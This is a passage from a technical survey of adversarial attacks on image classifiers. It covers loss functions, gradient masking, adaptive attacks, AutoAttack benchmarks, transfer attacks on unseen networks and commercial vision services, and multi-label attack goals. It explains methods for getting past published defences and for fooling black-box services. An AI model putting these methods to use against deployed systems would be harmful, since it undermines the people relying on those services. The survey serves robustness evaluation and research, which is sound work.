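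Another repair is to keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits first. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, start from an earlier method that divides all the logits by the current lead of the first class over the second. The lead is then always 1, however confident the network. They ask which lead, $t$, would be best instead of 1. Before a non-targeted attack succeeds, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to

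$$g = c\,(1 - p_{(1)}), \qquad c = \frac{t}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}},$$

where $p_{(1)}$ is the top class's probability after rescaling. Rounding adds an error of roughly fixed maximum size, so the relative error is smallest where $g$ is largest. If $t$ is too small, the factor $c$ shrinks the gradient. If it is too large, $1 - p_{(1)}$ collapses. Yu and colleagues derive separate conditions for non-targeted and targeted attacks, before and after success, and recompute the best $t$ at every step.

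For the photograph, the best value of $t$ is about 1.15, which makes $g$ only 1% larger than $t = 1$ does. This is consistent with their tests, which show little difference between the two versions. Some of their results for CIFAR-10 networks follow, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps per attack. AutoAttack is a much longer combination of attacks. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

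| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Yu and colleagues' loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| Uncovering limits (largest network) | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 65.95 | 65.87 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| YOPO | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.08 | 44.83 |

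The neural level sets network looks like the most robust of the five when attacked with cross-entropy, but switching to the margin loss halves its accuracy. The choice of loss matters much less for the other networks. The margin loss beat cross-entropy on 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested at this budget and did slightly worse on the other three. Its advantage was never more than 2.7 percentage points, except on neural level sets.

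Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to floating-point error. Their experiments don't fully establish this, because dividing the logits also changes how much weight the attack gives each wrong class, and so changes the attack's direction. Rounding is the likely cause when accuracy drops by 39 points, but when it drops by only two, the change of direction could be just as important.

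### One target at a time

An attacker who only wants an error can still benefit from choosing a target. The multi-targeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal and colleagues) runs a separate targeted attack for each wrong class, maximising $z_t - z_y$, and counts the image as broken if any run produces an error.

The advantage is easiest to see when the logits are linear. Each difference $z_t - z_y$ is then a linear function of the perturbation, so gradient ascent reaches its maximum within the budget from any starting point. The ordinary margin loss takes the largest of these differences. The maximum of several linear functions is convex and can have more than one local maximum within the budget. Gradient ascent can stop at a lower one, which is why half of the random starts fail in the paper's one-dimensional example.

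The guarantee does not apply to deep networks because they are not linear. The method still reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 network to 44.03% at a budget of 8/255, and topped their leaderboard of attacks.

Running a targeted attack on every class takes more computation, so when there are many classes, attackers usually try only those with the highest logits. A fair comparison would also give the non-targeted attack as many random restarts as the targeted attack has targets. Restarts help when the random starting point determines which class the attack moves toward, but they are an inefficient way to reach a class that few starting points lead to.

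### Defences that break the gradient

A confident network masks its gradients more or less by accident, while in other defences the masking results from the design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose inventors claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

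Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues run the network normally on the forward pass, but replace the encoding with a smooth ramp on the backward pass to get a usable gradient. This gradient is inexact but good enough over many steps. For defences that clean up an image before classifying it, for instance by JPEG compression, they often compute the gradient as if the cleaning left the image unchanged. They call the technique backward pass differentiable approximation.

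Some defences transform the image at random before each prediction. An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool one random draw. Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many draws $r$ of the randomness, using the identity

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x L_r(x)].$$

Ten draws per step were enough to reduce one such defence, which randomly switches off neurons, to 0% accuracy.

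The gap between reported and actual robustness was often enormous:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy its inventors reported | Accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
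| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

On the two ImageNet defences, the attacks also made the networks predict a randomly chosen target class every time. Athalye and colleagues set this harder goal for much the same reason as Kurakin and colleagues, which is that making a network mistake one breed of dog for another proves little.

The two defences that did not rely on broken gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its inventors' claims. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training (second row of the table) made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, because the encoding weakened the attack used in training and the network learned to resist only that weaker attack.

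Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of gradient masking: one-step attacks outperform iterative ones, gradient-free attacks outperform gradient-based ones, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss, raising the perturbation budget barely increases the success rate, or an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero. They warn that the list may not catch every case.

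### Attacks built for one defence

By 2020 nearly every paper that proposed a defence included an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen such defences from leading conferences and got past all of them with existing tools. The defences' developers had mostly reused attacks that had broken some earlier defence, without working out what would break their own.

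The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to mask its gradients. In each layer it keeps only the largest activations, here the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which activations are kept, so the loss jumps between small plateaus, and the slope of one plateau doesn't help predict the loss on the next. Tramèr and colleagues saw such jumps within a perturbation of 0.1%. They therefore estimated the average slope over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, which took two million evaluations per image. The defence's inventors had reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when they combined it with adversarial training. The attack reduced this to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

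Another of the thirteen defences tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and watching how the logits move. It reportedly caught 71.4% of them. Standard attacks give themselves away here. PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed, so its images have abnormally confident logits. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just across the boundary, where a little noise changes the prediction back. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

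$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

so that the altered image $x'$ would have the same logits as an innocent one. The attack always fooled the classifier, and depending on the settings the detector caught only 10% or 17% of the images. After they averaged this objective over the noise, it caught none.

This is a targeted attack with an unusually strict target, a whole vector of logits, yet it got past the detector more easily than a non-targeted attack. More generally, Tramèr and colleagues found that targeted objectives were sometimes simpler to formulate, even though any error counted as a success.

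One defence ended with the operation $\log(\exp(y))$, which returns $y$ in exact arithmetic. On a computer, it made the gradients unstable, and removing it broke the defence.

No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They did not try to reduce every network's accuracy to 0%, so the accuracies that remained after their attacks are weak evidence of how robust those networks are.

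### AutoAttack

Automation is still useful for catching the common mistakes. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each network:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which is non-targeted.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack, again aimed at one class at a time.
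- Square Attack, which changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It sees only the network's output scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Suppose one attack breaks the first and second of four images and another breaks the second and third. Robust accuracy is then 50% under either attack alone, but at most 25% under all four. Athalye and colleagues had already recommended counting this way instead of reporting accuracy under the single attack that does best on average.

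Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published networks. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. They did not need to study each defence first, so many of the original tests must have been weak even by the standards of general-purpose attacks.

*Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) describes AutoAttack as the standard benchmark for robustness. AutoAttack is also the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard and collection of defended networks. AutoAttack's main drawback is the computation it needs, which Yu and colleagues put at 4,900 iterations or more per image. On the "uncovering limits" network, their own loss brings accuracy within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's result in 100 steps. On the network with MMA training, it leaves accuracy 7 points higher than AutoAttack does, evidently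 because the other attacks in AutoAttack's combination find adversarial examples that their single run misses.

Even 200 steps of PGD can be too few. Huang and colleagues extended the attack to 500 steps on undefended networks, and in the worst-affected group it succeeded on 27.9% of the images that had withstood 200 steps.

AutoAttack is not the strongest attack available. Yu and colleagues cite LAFEAT, a 2021 attack that also uses a network's intermediate layers, as a single method that can do better. They also cite later work which found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of defences made of several networks.

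### Robust accuracy in 2026

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, retested several leading networks from RobustBench. The best CIFAR-10 network classified 93.7% of unaltered images correctly and 74.1% under attack at a budget of 8/255. On a sample of 5,000 ImageNet images, the best two networks classified 58.3% and 58.5% correctly under attack at a budget of 4/255. All of them use adversarial training.

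Defenses have improved since 2018, when Madry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. But a change that most people would overlook still makes the best network misclassify about a fifth of the test images. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes. On equally small images in 100 classes, the best network in Wang's comparison kept 42.7%.

Wang proposes a different final layer for such networks. The usual layer multiplies an image's internal features by a vector of weights for each class. Wang's layer instead measures the distance from the features to a typical example of each class, built from both the whole training set and the other images being classified at the same time. This change raised robust accuracy to 76.4% on CIFAR-10 and 60.6% on ImageNet.

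The new layer uses the old layer's predictions to sort images into classes, so a small perturbation can change its output abruptly. Wang acknowledges that this masks the gradient, and found that a first version, which used only the images being classified together, appeared robust only because of masking. To test the final version, Wang computed adversarial examples on two stand-ins, the original network and a smoothed copy of the new one, and also ran Square Attack. These tests are much more careful than most of those that Athalye and colleagues criticised, but an attack on a stand-in can miss weaknesses of the real network. The gain of 2.3 points is also small compared with how much later attacks have reduced the measured robustness of other defences.

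Much of a defence's measured gain can depend on the attack used to test it. Gonçalves and colleagues added a small module, which learns to rescale the network's internal signals, to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the module raised robust accuracy from 49.1% to 58.7% against 20-step PGD but only from 44.3% to 47.3% against AutoAttack, a gain less than a third as large. Two older modules in the same comparison, CAS and CIFS, did better than plain adversarial training under PGD but slightly worse under AutoAttack.

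### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou and colleagues reported a much larger gain in June 2026. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network picks a label and receives a reward if it is right, but half the time a random label replaces its choice to encourage exploration. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.8% accuracy under PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 7.0, compared with 5.0% for the same network with ordinary training.

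Few defended networks would withstand a budget of 7.0, which is 14 times the usual 0.5, so when one appears to, there is reason to suspect the attack. Even an undefended ResNet-18 kept 46.1% accuracy, probably because PGD was failing on it too. Zou and colleagues attribute the result to smoother representations in deeper networks, but Carlini and Wagner needed an average $L_2$ perturbation of only 0.51 to reach even the hardest target class on their undefended CIFAR-10 network.

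Zou and colleagues' other results settle the matter for the six-layer network. They also attacked it with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255, and its accuracy fell to 4.2%. Even if such an attack changes all 3,072 colour values by the full amount, the perturbation has an $L_2$ length of

$$\frac{16}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 3.5,$$

which is well inside the $L_2$ budget of 7.0. Every one of those successful perturbations was therefore available to the first attack. The network's true accuracy at that budget is at most 4.2%, and at least 51 of the reported 55.8 points reflect the failure of PGD.

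The reinforcement-learning network also shows the symptoms on Athalye and colleagues' list. Raising the $L_2$ budget from 1.0 to 7.0 lowered its accuracy only from 70% to 56%, while adversarial examples computed on the ordinarily trained network, without using the reinforcement-learning network's gradients, lowered it to 8.3%. The gradient also kept changing direction during the attack. Its cosine similarity from one step to the next was about −0.2, compared with 0.8 for ordinary training, so successive steps partly undid each other.

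Under AutoAttack, the network trained by reinforcement learning scored 12.0% and the ordinary one 11.6%. Zou and colleagues accept that this kind of training hides adversarial examples without removing them, but they count this as a practical benefit because many real evaluations still rely on PGD. That seems a poor argument for a defence, because an attacker only has to switch to a different attack.

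Their case for combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training is stronger. Under the first part of AutoAttack, the combination kept 36.3% accuracy, compared with 24.9% for adversarial training alone. After all four parts, the combination kept 32.4% and adversarial training alone kept 19.6%. The gap did not shrink as the attacks grew stronger, whereas it would have if masking explained all of it.

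Some masking remains, though. The combined network kept 48.6% under the $L_2$ attack with a budget of 7.0 but only 8.5% under the $L_\infty$ attack at 16/255, the same contradiction as before. Square Attack also removed 3 points after the three gradient-based attacks. The baseline is weak because both networks trained on one-step perturbations of at most 3/255, whereas Gonçalves and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained on ten-step perturbations of 8/255, kept 44.3% under AutoAttack.

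Zou and colleagues did not design an attack for their own defence, and they say such an attack might reveal further weaknesses. An obvious candidate is the averaging that defeated k-winners-take-all, since it was designed for gradients that change direction at every step.

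## Tests on networks the attacker cannot see

Someone attacking a commercial image-recognition service usually sees only its answers, so they cannot compute the network's gradient directly. Attackers commonly compute an adversarial example on another network, called a surrogate, and submit that image to the service. The example is said to transfer if it also fools the service's network.

In white-box tests on undefended networks, good targeted and non-targeted attacks succeeded every time and differed only in perturbation size. In transfer tests, their success rates differ too. A non-targeted example succeeds if any of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes scores higher than the true one on the unseen network, whereas a targeted example needs one particular class to score highest there, even though the attack never used that network's logits.

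### Five ImageNet networks and Clarifai

Liu, Chen and colleagues made the first large comparison of targeted and non-targeted attacks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). They chose 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) all classified correctly, and hand-picked a target label for each that was far in meaning from the true one. They attacked each network with 100 steps of the Adam optimiser and tested the resulting images on the other four.

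Every example worked on the surrogate used to make it. On the other networks, the non-targeted examples caused errors 61% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair of networks, averaging about 80%. The targeted examples produced the chosen label 0% to 4% of the time.

Even that low rate is better than chance. Over all 20 pairs, the attacks hit the target class 31 times in 2,000 attempts, whereas errors spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes would have hit it about twice. So a little information about the target did transfer between networks.

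The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0–255 scale. Later transfer tests usually use an $L_\infty$ budget of 16, which limits the root-mean-square change to at most 16. Changes below 2 were enough to fool the surrogate but transferred poorly.

Liu and colleagues then attacked four networks at once and tested on the fifth. For a target $t$, this ensemble attack minimises

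$$-\log \sum_i \alpha_i\, p_t^{(i)}(x'),$$

where $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the target and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The table compares the ensemble with the best single surrogate for each unseen network.

| Unseen network | Non-targeted, best single surrogate | Non-targeted, ensemble | Targeted, best single surrogate | Targeted, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
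| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The ensemble's non-targeted perturbations were smaller than before, at about 17, but its targeted ones were larger, at about 30. The targeted results for the ResNets also overstate how well the attack transfers, because two of the four surrogates were always closely related to the unseen network. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no closely related surrogates, and their targeted rates were much lower.

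Liu and colleagues also submitted 400 of their images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose networks and training data they knew nothing about. Clarifai describes an image with several labels from its own vocabulary, so they judged success by eye. They report that most of the non-targeted examples fooled it. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true class to 57% of the targeted examples computed on VGG-16 alone, but gave labels close to the target to only 2%. The figures for the ensemble were 76% and 18%. One photograph of rose hips, altered to be classified as "stupa" (a Buddhist shrine), received the labels "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

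### Why averaging gradients helps

A surrogate's gradient mixes directions that would also affect other networks with directions that matter only to that surrogate. As a simplified model, write the gradient from source $k$ as $g_k = s + n_k$, with a shared part $s$ and a private part $n_k$. The average over $K$ sources is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} g_k = s + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} n_k.$$

If the private parts are unrelated and of similar size, their average shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ while $s$ stays the same. An ensemble averages over networks. Input transformations average over altered copies of the image, such as randomly resized and padded ones, and momentum averages over the steps of the attack. The last two methods use only one network, so their private parts have more in common and cancel less completely.

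Wang, Ge and colleagues report results consistent with this in their 2026 benchmark, which uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255. The surrogate is ResNet-50 alone, except in the last row, where ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks are attacked together. ViT and Swin are transformers, a newer type of network that divides the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. The table shows non-targeted success rates in per cent.

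| Attack | On ResNet-50 itself | On ViT | On Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 49.2 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Many sign steps | 99.6 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Many steps with momentum | 99.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Momentum, random resizing and padding | 98.7 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| Momentum, four surrogates | 99.4 | 32.2 | 65.3 |

Using many steps instead of one doubled the success rate on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but lowered it on both transformers. The extra steps evidently exploited details of ResNet-50, which is what Dong and colleagues meant by saying that iterative attacks overfit.

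Some newer attacks look for a flat maximum, where the loss is also high at nearby points. Another network's loss surface always differs somewhat from the surrogate's, so a narrow peak on the surrogate may not be a peak on the other network. The best of these attacks in the benchmark reached 68.4% on ViT.

Averaging over networks does not guarantee that a target label transfers. The targeted form of the plain ensemble attack scored 0.0% on ViT and 0.9% on Swin.

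### More steps and a simpler loss

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) showed that much of the difficulty in transferring targeted examples came from stopping the attacks too early. Non-targeted attacks converge within a few steps, and researchers had typically run targeted attacks for 20 steps or fewer as well, whereas Zhao and colleagues ran them for 300. For several years before this, researchers had concluded that targeted examples hardly transfer unless the attacker trains extra networks for each target class.

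They also replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, $L = -z_t$, which raises the target's logit. Both versions below combine momentum, random resizing and padding, and gradient smoothing that imitates small shifts of the image. The budget is 16/255, and the figures are the percentage of cases in which the unseen network predicted the target.

| Surrogate and unseen network | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
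|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 11.2 |

After 20 steps the two losses look similar, so a short test would have hidden most of the advantage. Random resizing and padding helped targeted transfer most. Transfer stayed poor when Zhao and colleagues used momentum or the smoothing alone. They suggest that momentum makes the attack's direction more stable but doesn't aim it more accurately at a particular class.

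They attribute cross-entropy's stalling to its gradient at the target's logit, $p_t - 1$, which shrinks as the target's probability on the surrogate approaches 1. The logit loss's gradient is always −1. When the target has a single serious rival and its logit leads by 10, the cross-entropy gradient is about −0.00005. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes the same effect, with the target's lead growing quickly at first and then levelling off.

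The shrinking gradient can't be the whole reason, though, because Zhao and colleagues' attacks normalise each gradient and then take the sign of the running total, so the gradient's overall size makes no difference. Rounding may be another cause, as it also weakened cross-entropy attacks on defensive distillation.

Another possible cause is the direction of the gradient. Cross-entropy widens the gap between the target and the highest-scoring other classes on the surrogate, but those classes may be different on the unseen network. A further test by Zhao and colleagues favours this explanation. The Carlini–Wagner loss also widens the gap between the target and the highest-scoring other class, and although its gradient does not fade as the target's probability rises, it transferred consistently worse than the logit loss.

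Success also depends on where the target stands in the network's original ranking of the 1,000 classes. When Zhao and colleagues moved the target from second place to last, success fell from 83.8% to 52.8% with the logit loss and from 89.9% to 25.1% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy was the better loss for the second-ranked class, where a targeted attack is close to a non-targeted one.

Another test used 100 images and four surrogates to attack Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. A non-targeted attack succeeded only if the true class disappeared from the list, while a targeted attack succeeded if the target appeared anywhere in it. Compared with the usual rules, which count only the top prediction, these favour targeted attacks. Non-targeted attacks still succeeded more often, at 51% with either the logit loss or cross-entropy. Targeted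 attacks succeeded 18% of the time with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy.

### Transfer rates in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues ran about a hundred attacks under one protocol, with 10 steps for non-targeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, OPS had the highest non-targeted success rates. It averages gradients over many random transformations and perturbations of the image. L2T had the highest targeted success rates on undefended networks. It learns at each step which combination of transformations to apply. Both were originally non-targeted attacks. The table gives their success rates in per cent on networks other than the surrogate.

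| Unseen network | OPS, non-targeted | L2T, non-targeted | OPS, targeted | L2T, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 98.8 | 95.1 | 19.7 | 80.5 |
| Inception v3 (convolutional) | 98.7 | 90.7 | 27.3 | 79.4 |
| ViT (transformer) | 90.6 | 63.2 | 13.0 | 41.5 |
| Swin (transformer) | 96.3 | 86.4 | 24.8 | 84.3 |
| Visformer (transformer) | 97.1 | 88.0 | 34.3 | 93.6 |
| Adversarially trained network | 60.9 | 48.6 | 45.2 | 0.2 |

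Across the seven undefended networks other than the surrogate, the best non-targeted attack has an average success rate of 96.5%, and the best targeted attack 77.6%. This gap is far smaller than the one Liu and colleagues found in 2016. It is widest on ViT, where the rates are 90.6% and 41.5%.

The different numbers of steps make the comparison uneven. On Visformer, the targeted form of L2T produced the chosen class for 93.6% of the images, but the non-targeted form caused errors on only 88.0%. The non-targeted attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples that existed, possibly because 10 steps were too few.

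The last row, for the adversarially trained network, is harder to interpret. Even the weakest non-targeted attacks scored about 40%, probably because the network misclassified many of the images before any attack. OPS produced the target 45.2% of the time, while no other targeted attack in the benchmark exceeded 0.3%. OPS also did better on this network than on any undefended network except its own surrogate, which is strange and needs checking. Wang, Ge and colleagues do not discuss this result, and write that all the targeted attacks in OPS's group do poorly against defences. They also rank Everywhere first in the group, although L2T equals or beats it on every network in their table.

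Even so, their criticism of earlier comparisons is well founded. Several papers tested a new attack only against weak older ones, and some of these new attacks were worse than methods that already existed. AI-FGTM, for example, averages 36.3% in the benchmark, less than plain momentum at 38.3%. Other papers compared an input transformation with attacks that use none, which tend to be weaker anyway. Some never saved their adversarial images as ordinary files, so they skipped the rounding of pixel values that a real upload would involve. Many recent attacks also compute gradients on many copies of the image at every step, so the number of steps doesn't show how much computation they use.

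*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) shows that the first problem persists. It reports 71.3% on a ViT with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 21.8 points above its best baseline, BFA. In the benchmark, BFA scores 52.7% on ViT and OPS scores 90.6%, so the comparison apparently left out the strongest existing attack.

The version of a network can matter as much as the attack. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests, images made with their logit attack on ResNet-50 caused VGG-16 to predict the target class 62.7% of the time. In the benchmark, with the same budget and number of steps, the rate was only 22.8%, and even on ResNet-50, the surrogate, the attack succeeded on just 57.2% of images. Part of the difference may come from the newer ResNet weights that Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend, which are more robust because they were trained with stronger data augmentation.

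Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that a perturbation budget of 16/255 can damage an image enough to cause errors in many networks, even if they share no particular weakness. They used only images that every network classified correctly. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to three newer networks, OPS caused errors on 71.9% of these images at 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255. Damage alone doesn't explain the higher figure, since ordinary PGD transferred only 6.2% of the time at the same budget. But the high non-targeted rates clearly depend on that budget. OPS reached a chosen target on 11.7% of the images at 16/255, though these runs had only 10 steps, which is too few for a targeted attack to converge.

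### Why the target label is harder to transfer

To look for a geometric explanation, Liu and colleagues moved one photograph, of an anemone fish, along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it, and plotted what each of the five networks predicted at every point of this plane. The boundary around the correct class lay in nearly the same place for all five, but farther out they disagreed about which wrong class came next. Each network predicted at most 21 of the 1,000 labels across the whole plane, so most possible target labels appeared nowhere in it.

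On this account, a perturbation that leaves the true class's region on one network also leaves it on the others, but lands in a different class than on the first. One image and one plane are weak evidence for this. The Clarifai results support the account better, because 57% of the targeted images left the true class there and 2% landed near the target.

Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular. The size of the perturbations helps explain how attacks could still transfer. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a root-mean-square change of 23 has an $L_2$ length of about 35 on the scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner needed an average length of only 0.32 to reach the easiest target class on ImageNet and 0.96 to reach a random one. So a perturbation could fool the unseen network if 1% of its length pointed in a useful direction, or 3%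 for a chosen class. These shares correspond to cosine similarities of 0.01 and 0.03, which are easy to mistake for zero but larger than the value for random noise, typically less than 0.003. The estimate is rough, since Carlini and Wagner used another network and larger images.

Geometry doesn't explain why separately trained networks agree. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that networks learn the same "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class well in ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. To test this, they perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified ordinary test images with good accuracy, so the perturbations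 must have contained patterns that accompany the chosen classes in ordinary images.

However, these perturbations were targeted, and a different network could learn from them. If only shared non-robust features mattered, target labels should transfer well too. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that disturbing non-robust features is enough to cause an error, but that producing a chosen class on another network takes robust features that people would recognise as well. When they removed the limit on perturbation size, the perturbations began to resemble the target objects.

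Results with more robust surrogates only partly support the division that Zhao and colleagues draw between targeted and non-targeted attacks. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that slightly robust surrogates are better for targeted transfer, because their examples carry over many internal features to other networks instead of relying on a few fragile ones. But *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that robust surrogates improve transfer in general, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues got 78.5% non-targeted transfer at 16/255 using ordinary PGD on an adversarially trained Swin. Robust features therefore seem to help with both kinds of attack.

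Evidence also suggests that networks share less than Ilyas and colleagues' account implies. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), non-robust features learned under one kind of training, such as learning from labels, are hardly useful to networks trained in another way, such as by filling in hidden parts of images. Adversarial examples also transfer poorly between these networks. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) describes attacks on four classifiers with the same architecture and training data. For each of 25 images, the attacks could fool any chosen subset of the four and leave the rest unaffected. This shows that some perturbations fool only some of the networks, but the attacks needed access to all four, so it doesn't show that an ordinary attack would find such perturbations.

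Transfer also depends on which network serves as the surrogate. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, 62.7% of targeted examples made on ResNet-50 transferred to VGG-16, but only 11.2% transferred in the other direction. Feature overlap alone can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. They suggest that ResNet's skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, may be the reason. The surrogate therefore affects how well an attack finds what the networks share, and part of the gap that Liu and colleagues measured arose because their attacks were weak. With ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, L2T now gets ViT to choose the attacker's target from 999 wrong classes for 41.5% of the images, which would hardly be possible if the two networks placed their classes independently.

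## What changes mathematically when several labels can be true at once

When an attacker removes the true class from a multiclass network's prediction, exactly one other class replaces it. In a multi-label network, as Mahmood and Elhamifar point out in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, removing a label can change none, some or all of the others. The attacker therefore also has to decide what should happen to the other labels, and find one perturbation that achieves all of this.

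### Goals for a set of labels

Song and colleagues write $y_i = 1$ if label $i$ is truly present and $y_i = -1$ if it is absent, and $h_i(x)$ for the network's decision about that label. Their two goals are

$$\text{non-targeted:}\quad h_i(x+\delta) \neq y_i \ \text{ for at least one label } i,$$

$$\text{targeted:}\quad h_a(x+\delta) = -y_a \ \text{ for all } a \in A, \qquad h_b(x+\delta) = y_b \ \text{ for all } b \in B.$$

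$A$ is the change set and $B$ is the keep set. They can't overlap, and $A$ can't be empty. The attacker ignores any label in neither set. A label has only two possible values, so putting it in $A$ determines its target value.

For the photograph of the cyclist, the network predicts the labels person, bicycle and vehicle. An attacker who wants to remove the bicycle label and keep the person label, but doesn't care about the vehicle label, chooses $A = \{\text{bicycle}\}$ and $B = \{\text{person}\}$.

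Some papers define the goal differently. *MLA-CoE* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) specifies the complete list of labels the network should output, which leaves no labels to ignore. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack as successful once the network outputs a certain number of labels, whichever they are.

A multiclass network with $K$ classes gives the attacker $K - 1$ targets. A network with $l$ labels has $2^l$ possible outputs, and all but the original are possible targets, which makes $2^l - 1$. The attacker therefore has 19 targets with 20 classes, but 1,048,575 with the 20 labels of PASCAL VOC. There are even more possible goals if the attacker can ignore some labels. Each label can then go into $A$, into $B$ or into neither, and $A$ can't be empty, so there are $3^l - 2^l$ different goals, or about 3.5 billion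 for 20 labels.

The number of possible label sets matters most to an attacker who wants to prepare perturbations in advance. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025), in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, look for perturbations that work on any image. Learning a separate one for each set of labels to be changed would require 53,130 perturbations just to cover sets of five from 25 labels. They instead learn one perturbation per label and add the ones they need, but they found that this fails if the perturbations are learned independently.

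The non-targeted goal doesn't get harder in this way because, as in a multiclass network, it is only as hard as the easiest targeted one. Here that means flipping any single label and ignoring the rest, so the attacker compares only $l$ distances, not $2^l - 1$. Each label added to the network gives the attacker one more way to succeed, even if the label is absent from the image, since reporting a sheep that isn't there is also an error.

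It is also easy to meet this goal by accident. Song and colleagues used a network that got about 5% of its label decisions wrong on unaltered PASCAL VOC images, an average of one wrong label per image with 20 labels. They therefore define adversarial examples only for labels that the network originally gets right.

### How the labels affect one another

In a softmax, the derivative of one class's probability with respect to another class's logit is

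$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = -p_i\,p_j \qquad (i \neq j),$$

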